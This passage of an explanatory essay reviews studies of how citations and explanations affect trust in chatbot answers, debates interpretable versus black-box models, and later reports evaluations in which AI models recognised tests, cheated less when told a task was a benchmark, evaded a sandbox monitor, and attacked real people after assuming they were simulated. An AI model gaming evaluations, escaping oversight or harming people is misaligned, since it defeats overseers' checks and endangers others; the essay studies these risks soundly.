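| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, as in most of the earlier experiments on explanation. Sources made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones. Kim and colleagues do not report the increase for correct answers as statistically significant, but they do report a significant difference between the effects on correct and wrong answers (p = 0.002). People who saw both explanations and sources accepted the most correct answers, but they also accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only sources.

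When Theta gave no sources, people followed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones because of how the researchers chose the questions. They tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. So many participants probably held the wrong belief already, and Theta's wrong answers confirmed it. Some of them would have given the same answer without Theta, so the 78.2% overstates how far they relied on it.

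Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, people were also more confident in their final choice if the answer had sources, averaging 5.43 out of 7 compared with 4.92 for answers given alone. But sources left more room for doubt than explanations did. After a wrong answer, 47.1% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it came with sources, compared with 27.6% if it came with an explanation.

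In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted it. They could do this because Theta made the mistakes and the web pages were mostly right.

An explanation can also expose a wrong answer by contradicting it. Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent in this way, against 83.3% when it was consistent. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text and did not assign them at random, so people may have agreed less because they knew more about those three topics. None of the explanations for correct answers was inconsistent, so the study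 doesn't show whether contradictions would also make people less likely to agree with correct answers.

### How the system's accuracy changes the comparison

Sources did well in this experiment partly because Theta was wrong half the time, which gave people many mistakes to catch. The better a system is, the more its users lose by rejecting correct answers. The agreement rates above make it possible to estimate how users would do with a system of any accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right:

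User's accuracy = (system's accuracy × agreement with correct answers) + (system's error rate × disagreement with wrong answers)

For answers with sources from a system that is right half the time, this gives 0.5 × 73.4% + 0.5 × 31.8%, or 52.6%.

| What comes with the answer | System right 50% of the time | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
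| Sources | 52.6% | 63.0% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Explanations are better than sources once the system is right more than about 75% of the time. Giving people both is always better than giving them only an explanation, and it is better than giving them only sources once accuracy passes about 57%. On these figures, the designer of a fairly accurate chatbot should add sources to its explanations rather than replace the explanations with sources.

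These percentages count both kinds of mistake equally, which may be wrong when the stakes are high. For every 100 answers from the system that is right 95% of the time, people who see sources would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers than people who see explanations, but reject about 4.6 more correct ones. Sources would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true for a patient who could take the wrong dose of a drug, but it is not true for someone choosing between two restaurants.

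The calculation is an illustration, because it assumes that people would agree with right and wrong answers at the same rates whatever the system's accuracy. In practice, they would probably rely more on a system they had seen answer correctly 95% of the time. The participants never learned whether Theta was right, and the questions were harder than most. Someone who accepted every answer from the more accurate system would score 95%, far above any figure in the table.

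### Links as a badge

The links in that experiment supported the answers, but chatbots often cite pages that don't. Li and Aral tested whether people notice. They showed some participants answers from Google's AI search with reference links and others the same answers without them. The links raised average trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. These effects were small but statistically significant, and they were larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

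In some of the answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not a significant difference. Participants spent the most time per page on the first answer, but those who got a bad link there didn't trust the later answers any less. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an entirely invented list of references.

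Two of Google's nine answers had faulty references before the researchers changed anything. One was a response to a search for government policies against inflation. It recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. The links still made people trust this answer significantly more.

Another group first read a general description of how Google's AI search works, including its advantages and limitations. On average, this had no effect on trust, although people who had never used generative AI became more willing to share the answers. The result is compatible with the effect of explanations in the experiment with Theta, because those explanations gave reasons for a particular answer, while this description was the same for all nine answers.

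Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, went further and replaced all the citations shown to some participants with ones from other people's questions. The 303 participants each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Software found the original citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer.

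Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust even when they were random, though matching citations raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. The researchers had expected five to be more convincing, and suggest that one may be enough to confirm the answer in the reader's mind. The matching citations, which they called "valid", were the top search results, and the published method includes no check that the pages supported the answers.

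The two experiments differ on whether bad links reduce trust in an answer, possibly because they used different numbers of bad links. A person in the random group who looked at any citation would have seen an address unrelated to the question, while a person in the other experiment had to find the one bad link among several good ones.

Neither experiment measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so their results are compatible with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found. Some participants who saw Theta's answers also wrote that links in themselves made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". Twenty-nine people said they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources. The presence of links didn't indicate accuracy in the experiment, because the researchers had added them to right and wrong answers equally often. The September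 audit of Google's health overviews also found that overviews with and without citations were about equally accurate.

People may also infer too much from a citation. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT. Nine believed that its responses described somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, some because of the citations. One said that a citation implies that the information came from that source. But the tests of citation faithfulness showed that a system may write the answer first and find the source later.

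### How often people check

Sources can only correct a mistake if somebody looks at them, and most people in these experiments didn't.

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud on a video call | Looking at a source | 63.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, 308 people online | Opening a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
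| Ding and colleagues, 197 people who saw citations | Holding the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Li and Aral, 785 people who saw links | Not measured separately | About 6 seconds longer per page than without links |

People opened sources most often when a researcher was watching, so that rate probably overstates what they do alone. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Those 45 accounted for more than half of the answers checked. An average click rate therefore hides the difference between a small group who check regularly and a majority who trust the links without opening them.

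In the think-aloud study, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One participant wanted to know how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources and noticed the mistake.

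The online experiment shows the same advantage on a larger scale. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Part of this gap may arise because careful participants are more likely both to open links and to answer correctly. The random assignment of sources gives firmer evidence that they helped, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from reading them. When Theta was wrong, even people who left their sources unopened did slightly better than people given no sources, who answered correctly 19.5% of the time.

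Most people who opened a source after getting a wrong answer still ended up with the wrong answer. The page may not have settled the question, or they may have looked at it only briefly.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this account, people check because they are already suspicious. But they could also have become suspicious after seeing an irrelevant address, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

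What people find when they check sources seems to affect their trust. Random citations that people had inspected earned an answer no more trust than no citations at all (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10, not a significant difference). Random citations may therefore stop raising trust once someone inspects them, though participants inspected citations on only 193 answers, and some of those citations matched the answer rather than being random. People who opened Theta's sources rated its answers as less well justified than people who didn't, by 0.79 points on a seven-point scale for wrong answers and 0.25 for correct ones. If the people who opened sources had simply been more suspicious from the start, the two gaps should have been closer in size.

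Outside experiments, the evidence comes from how people reply to chatbots. Biswas and Lin analysed existing chat records and found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of relevant exchanges. A minority again did much of the checking. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because people can tell something is wrong when code fails.

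Asking a chatbot to confirm its answer is a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system, which may change a correct answer when a user doubts it. The records also contain no clicks, so they can't show how often users open sources.

In the records, answers that appealed to research, reports or experts were hardly more likely than others to contain a web address (a correlation of 0.03), so an answer that mentions evidence may not link to any. Users were more likely to ask for support or dispute an answer when it contained a web address. They may have found faults by reading the linked page, or chatbots may give links more often on contested subjects.

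### Making checks easier

If few people open links, designers can show the evidence beside the answer or point out where it is missing. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested both approaches in *Trust Me on This*, using pairs of answers to 30 questions. In each pair, the stronger answer drew on passages that covered the question well, while the weaker one drew on passages that covered a single aspect of it, or only on what the model had learned in training. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with information about the answers' quality.

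For some questions, the stronger answer listed its supporting passages or linked each statement to one. The weaker answer carried a notice saying, for example, that it had "no traceable origin" and could not be attributed to specific documents. For other questions, the notice named topics the answer had left out. Participants preferred the stronger answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 with it.

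The notices came close to telling participants which answer to choose, and a system that admitted its weaknesses so openly would be easier to judge than most. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a plain warning about missing sources, but not that they would discover the problem from the links themselves. It was also small, with only 21 participants, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

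More surprisingly, participants did not prefer the stronger answer in 135 cases. Their comments suggest that some valued practical advice or clear examples more than support, and that some relied on what they already knew. Sources often determined which answer people preferred on factual questions, but people dismissed them on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is the best. That seems reasonable, since citing a critic who prefers one film doesn't show that the reader should prefer it too.

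*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes the evidence even easier to inspect. It answers questions about records of website visits and links each figure to the calculation behind it. If it reports that 31.3% of certain shoppers abandoned their carts, a user can hover over the number and see that 67.3% put something in the cart, 36% went on to the checkout, and the difference is 31.3%. Such a citation is both an explanation and a source, because it shows the steps and leads back to the data. Many chatbots offer only the computer code for such a calculation, which a manager who doesn't program can't use.

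The researchers tested this in two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). They saw the statements alone, with the code or with the linked calculation. All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, but four in the second contained errors, such as a figure for one age group that the system had calculated from customers of all ages.

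| Average rating | No support | Code | Linked calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw the linked calculations told correct statements from wrong ones far better than the other groups. People with no support rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the correct ones. Those who saw the code had the evidence they needed but were undecided about the wrong statements, probably because tracing an error through code takes skill and patience. In the maze experiments, too, an explanation helped only if people could check it quickly.

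The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations, because the system also marked wrong statements and the conflicting figures in red. In ordinary use, a system would have to detect its own mistake before it could mark it. Participants also didn't have to decide to check the statements, since the calculation was already open beside each one. Law and colleagues measured how accurate the statements seemed, and caution that people who recognise a wrong figure may still not make a better decision.

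After seeing errors, the group with linked calculations rated the chatbot as less reliable than the group with code did (0.77 against 1.80 on the same scale). Four of the chatbot's ten statements were wrong, so the lower rating was the better judgement. A company that measured success by users' trust would have judged the code better and kept it.

Colour-coding claims can also discourage reading. Li and Aral showed one group answers with claims highlighted in green if the search engine had found matching evidence, and in orange if it couldn't support them or had found evidence against them. This highlighting lowered average trust by 0.16 points, more than links raised it. Trust fell further when an answer had only orange highlights. Some loss of trust was appropriate, because the orange claims faced conflicting evidence online. But people who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less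 on each page, which suggests that they relied on the colours instead of examining the claims.

A less intrusive option is to put sources above the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest this because a satisfying explanation may remove the wish to look further. In their experiment, people opened sources for 28.2% of correct answers without an explanation and 25.0% of those with one, a drop too small to be certain of. The drop was much bigger in the fact-checking experiment from January 2026. Kim and colleagues also suggest that software could look for contradictions within an answer and highlight them, but they did not test either idea.

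### What checking costs

All of these designs take up people's time. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not. An extra minute is a short time to spend before taking a medicine, but it adds up for someone who uses a chatbot all day.

The same experiment allows a rough estimate of what users gain from that time. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and a user opens sources for 100 answers, which would take about an hour and three-quarters. At the rates above, the user would catch only 0.6 more of the five wrong answers than someone who opened nothing, but would accept about 6.6 more of the 95 correct ones. Most of the benefit would come from confirming correct answers that the user might otherwise have rejected. These figures assume that opening the sources caused the whole difference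 in accuracy, which is generous, and the experiment's questions were unusually hard.

Designers can also force people to think before they rely on a system, but Biswas and Lin note that this takes effort, and people tend to dislike the versions that help them most. A company that competes for users has little reason to adopt a design that makes its product slower and less pleasant, even if users would make fewer mistakes.

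Opening a few links at random is a quicker way to judge a chatbot than checking every citation. If 30% of its citations don't support the statements they are attached to, a user who opens five has an 83% chance of finding at least one failure. But if only 5% fail, the chance is 23%, so five good links are weak evidence that the rest are sound. Sampling is also not enough when a decision depends on one fact. If a bank's model recommends refusing a loan because of two missed payments, the loan officer has to check those payments in the applicant's file, even if many other files turned out to be correct.

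## Can a reliable system be trusted in high-stakes use if nobody can explain it?

A loan officer can check an applicant's file for two missed payments, but the file doesn't show whether a model that predicts a default is right. If the model is too complex to follow, the officer can judge it only by its record of past predictions. Some philosophers think a good record justifies using such a model even when a mistake could damage someone's health or lose them their home. Others want to know how it works before anyone depends on it.

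### The case for performance

Doctors have often used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues from these examples that patients need a system to work more than they need their doctor to know why it works. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that makes up for that risk.

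A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that 7.7% of patients given either of two such drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those given a placebo.

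The comparison with drugs also counts against many AI systems. Doctors can trust an unexplained drug because trials measured what happened to the patients who took it, whereas developers often test a diagnostic model only on whether its diagnoses are correct. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) points out that better diagnoses don't automatically make patients healthier, since doctors may ignore or misread them. A developer can also update a model overnight, whereas aspirin stays the same. London's argument therefore supports using an unexplained model after a trial with real doctors and patients, but gives much less support to using one that has only scored well on old records.

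*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) offers a more general theory called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. The evidence of reliability can include tests of the software, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

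A doctor still has to decide which of a model's accuracy records applies to the patient. A model may diagnose 95% of all patients correctly but only 70% of those with a rare condition, so the overall figure would be a poor reason to believe its diagnosis of a patient with that condition. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) stress in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that good reason to believe a result is not enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma accept this. If a model reliably predicts that an operation would give a patient six more months of life, the doctor may believe the prediction, but whether to operate depends on what the patient wants to do with those months.

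Another argument for judging a system by its performance is that people are black boxes too. John Zerilli and colleagues observe in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Nobody asks a loan officer to explain what happened in their brain, so it seems unfair to demand the equivalent from a machine.

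However, the reasons loan officers give are only part of why people trust them. A manager can question an officer, compare the answers with other decisions and dismiss the officer for lying. One officer's prejudice affects a few hundred applicants, but if fifty banks buy the same model, they will all repeat its mistakes. Banks can also often choose a model that people can read, whereas nobody can redesign a loan officer to be easier to understand. If that model is just as accurate, holding machines to a higher standard has very little downside.

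### The case for understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that models that are both accurate and explainable are available far more often than people assume. Many researchers believe that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. The US defence research agency DARPA described this as an "inherent tension" when it launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income, age or blood pressure. Once developers have prepared such data well, simple models often do as well as complex ones.

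Readable models can even end up more accurate, because developers can see errors and correct the data before trying again. Rudin therefore wants banks, courts and hospitals to use a black box for high-stakes decisions only if its supporters have shown that no readable model is as accurate.

Rudin and Joanna Radin (2019) describe a 2018 competition that asked teams to build a black box from the credit-scoring company FICO's loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team found that a readable model came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of the best black box they could train, so they submitted the readable model instead. Rudin and Radin also recall a conference audience that was asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of killing the patient and a robot surgeon that had a 2% risk but could not answer questions. All but one person chose the robot. Rudin and Radin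 object that the choice did not include a robot that was both safe and understandable. The slider that Nussberger and colleagues used likewise did not let people choose a system that was both accurate and understandable.

#### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mistake that accuracy tests would have missed. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. But another model produced rules that people could read, including the mistaken one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

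*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains why a model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

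Suppose 1,000 asthma patients catch pneumonia, and 50 would die with intensive care but 150 would die without it. A model trained on the hospital's records, in which such patients received intensive care, predicts a 5% risk of death, and a test on more of those records confirms the figure. If the hospital then sends these patients home because their risk looks low, 150 of them die. The prediction was accurate only for patients who received intensive care, and the hospital used it as a reason to withhold that care.

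The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody knew what else it had learned. By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that separated patients who died from those who survived at least as well as the black boxes they compared it with. Doctors could also see the asthma rule in the model and remove it.

People who judge a model by its performance can reply that a trial would have exposed the problem, but only after more asthma patients had died. The trial's overall result might also have looked good if the model improved care for everyone else, so the researchers would have needed to think of counting asthma patients separately.

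Reading a model's rules doesn't always help people catch its mistakes either. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was absurd. An equally false rule about an obscure blood test might have looked like a discovery. In some of the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting its mistake.

#### How far the argument reaches language models

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like credit scoring and much weaker for chatbots. Rudin and Radin cite image-recognition models that became easier to interpret without losing much accuracy, and suggest that a readable model may always be possible because few people have tried to build one. But nobody has built a readable model that can answer questions or write text as well as a large language model, so Rudin's own rule would permit a language model where the task requires one.

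It would not let a bank use a language model to decide on loans just because the model can also read the application letters. The bank could use the model to find the applicant's income and debts in the documents, ask an officer to check the figures against the page, and calculate the score with a readable points system. Only the reading would then depend on a black box.

#### What doctors do with the output

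Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can be better for patients if doctors use it more or understand it better. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases. If a black box is right in 95% of cases, but the doctor follows it only half the time and can't tell when it is right, the doctor will be right in 87.5% of cases. With a readable model that is right in 91% of cases and that the doctor follows nine times in ten, the doctor will be right in 89.9%.

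Whether doctors behave like this is less certain. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected algorithms more often when they found them opaque. But the short formula in the apartment experiments didn't make people follow the model more closely. Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly was an easier way to reduce resistance. Hatherley and colleagues argue more convincingly that accuracy matters less for some tools. A pathologist who wants software only to mark suspicious areas on a slide will examine those areas anyway.

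Hatherley and colleagues don't think that explanations added to a black box afterwards can settle the dispute. Such explanations only approximate the model, and may highlight part of a breast scan without showing why it is suspicious, which is little help to a doctor who disagrees. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can help doctors understand what a system does, make more accurate decisions and justify them. The claim about accuracy is doubtful as a general rule, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across 106 experiments.

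Some of the disagreement disappears if a doctor makes the final decision. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. A doctor's oversight only helps, however, if the doctor can notice the system's mistakes. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were in charge of their ship but did not notice that it was off course.

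#### Reasons as something people are owed

Accuracy can't replace an explanation if the person affected has a right to one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends such a moral right in *The Right to Explanation*. People can't easily avoid institutions such as employers, banks and welfare offices, and they need to know the rules to plan their lives and to object when an institution applies those rules wrongly. Knowing that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't help a rejected applicant do either.

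This argument applies more to loans than to medical scans. A patient seldom needs to contest how software found a tumour, but does need to know why a hospital refused treatment. As in any appeal, the explanation also has to give the actual reasons for the decision.

Requiring explanations can still make a system less accurate. If a bank accepts two percentage points less accuracy so that it can explain its decisions, it will decide wrongly about two more applicants in every 100, whose interests also matter. Rudin's findings suggest that credit scoring rarely requires this trade-off.

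### How long a clean record has to be

Even people who are happy to trust a record need to know how much a record can prove. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at rate p, its chance of completing n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5% to find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in 20.

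| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate they can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Many uses of AI don't require such a long record. If doctors misdiagnose 10% of rashes and a model misdiagnoses 5%, a test on 3,000 patients will show the difference clearly. London's case is strongest for mistakes like these, which are common enough to count. Rare disasters are much harder to test for. A chatbot that answered 100 million medical questions a year and gave dangerous advice once in a million times would do so 100 times a year. Showing that the rate was no higher would take three million trials without a dangerous answer.

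A company running 1,000 copies of a model could finish three million one-minute trials in 50 hours. A doctor who spent five minutes judging each answer would need about 140 years of full-time work. The company could have another model judge the answers, but it would first have to find out how often that model misses dangerous advice.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the company makes three million trials by wording each of 1,000 questions in 3,000 ways, it may learn little more than it would from 1,000 trials, because a gap in the model's knowledge will affect every wording of a question. The asthma rule would have passed a test on old hospital records, however many records the test contained.

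An auditor who understands how a system works can sometimes prove things about it that testing can't. If a bank's points system has no entry for postcode, the auditor can see that two files which differ only in postcode will always get the same score. With a black box, the auditor would have to test a great many pairs of files, and even then could only put an upper bound on how often postcode changes the score.

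### Models that recognise tests

The calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Passing more of these tests would not have shown that the cars were clean on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

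Language models now often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

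The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, since it might be just as suspicious with ordinary customers. It also doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it behaves differently.

In a small experiment, a researcher who writes as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Testing the model only with that line would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs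 without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the result tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. Investigators used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in automated audits. In 43% of them, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how these choices changed, or whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

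During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. A model that can convince itself of this in a test could also do so when used in a hospital.

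#### Watching models in use

If tests can't stand in for real use, a company can monitor the model while people use it. AISI found that monitoring is getting harder too. In one experiment, it asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do. A monitoring program checked the models' actions but didn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 without the model's usual safeguards.

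Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing it down. Without writing out the steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These findings come from the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

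### What a judgement of low risk rests on

Developers release these models anyway, so they need some grounds for judging them safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its argument draws on limits on what the models could do in secret, experience with earlier models, tests of their behaviour, and safeguards that would stop or reduce the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rated the risk as low. Its previous report had rated it very low, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

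METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

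Trusting a model because its abilities are limited is different from trusting aspirin. A bank might let a new trainee approve loans of up to €500 before it knows whether the trainee is honest or competent, because little can go wrong. That is a good reason, but it no longer applies once the trainee can approve mortgages. Likewise, a judgement based on a model's limited abilities has to be made again for each more capable model.

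METR's earlier reviews relied on similar grounds. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, based on experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also considered that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of public use test a model under real conditions far more times than any laboratory could. But the record includes only the failures that somebody noticed, and it provides no evidence about situations that haven't come up yet.

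The October review also had limits. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The public still has to take METR's word for much of this, just as patients rely on a regulator's approval.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on alignment tests. She therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and the public can see which evaluators do good work. Companies will want to keep some of that evidence secret,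 and publishing test questions can make the tests easier for models to recognise.

### Looking inside instead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability research to provide the missing explanation. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compares the aim to a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, regardless of its answers in tests. He argues that companies can't use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but feared that models would become extremely powerful before researchers could understand them.

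Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to this kind of hope a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. His main doubt is whether interpretability can show that a model is not deceptive. Finding a pattern that represents deception would tell researchers something important, but if they find none, they have no good way to tell whether the model is honest or their tools missed the pattern. Nanda thinks behavioural tests have the same weakness. He recommends using both, along with monitoring and other safeguards, so that one method may catch what another misses.

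How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same deceptive models as the first. If each check misses 20% of them and the errors are independent, only 4% will get past both. If both checks miss the same models, the second adds nothing.

Research since then supports Nanda on reliability. Anthropic's J-lens misses most of a model's internal activity, so finding nothing wrong with it proves little. But interpretability tools also detected signs that awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices, which someone who saw only the model's output could easily have missed. Amodei was right that looking inside a model can reveal things that tests don't, but it can't yet certify that a model is safe to use.

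### When a source is enough

For factual claims, a good source can make much of this dispute unnecessary. If a hospital chatbot states the maximum dose of a drug and links to the official drug guide, a pharmacist can check that the figure is in the guide and applies to the patient. The pharmacist can do this without knowing how the chatbot works, how often it has been right or whether it behaves differently in tests.

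Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong dose once in 100 answers, and a pharmacist who checks an answer catches 95% of the mistakes. If the pharmacist checks every answer, one wrong dose gets through in every 2,000 answers. If the pharmacist opens the source only about a quarter of the time, as people did in the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, one gets through in about every 130. To achieve the first figure, the hospital has to make checking part of somebody's job, because providing links doesn't ensure that anyone opens them.

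Sources are much less useful for predictions, as the loan officer found. A hospital model that predicts sepsis can cite a patient's temperature and blood tests, but doctors still have to judge the model's prediction by how accurate its past predictions were.

An AI agent can cite a correct source and still carry out an action incorrectly. For example, an agent that adjusts prescriptions might cite the right guideline and calculate the right dose, but enter it in the wrong patient's record. A pharmacist who checked only the guideline would miss the error. The pharmacist needs to see the prescription, with the patient's name on it, before anyone gives the drug.

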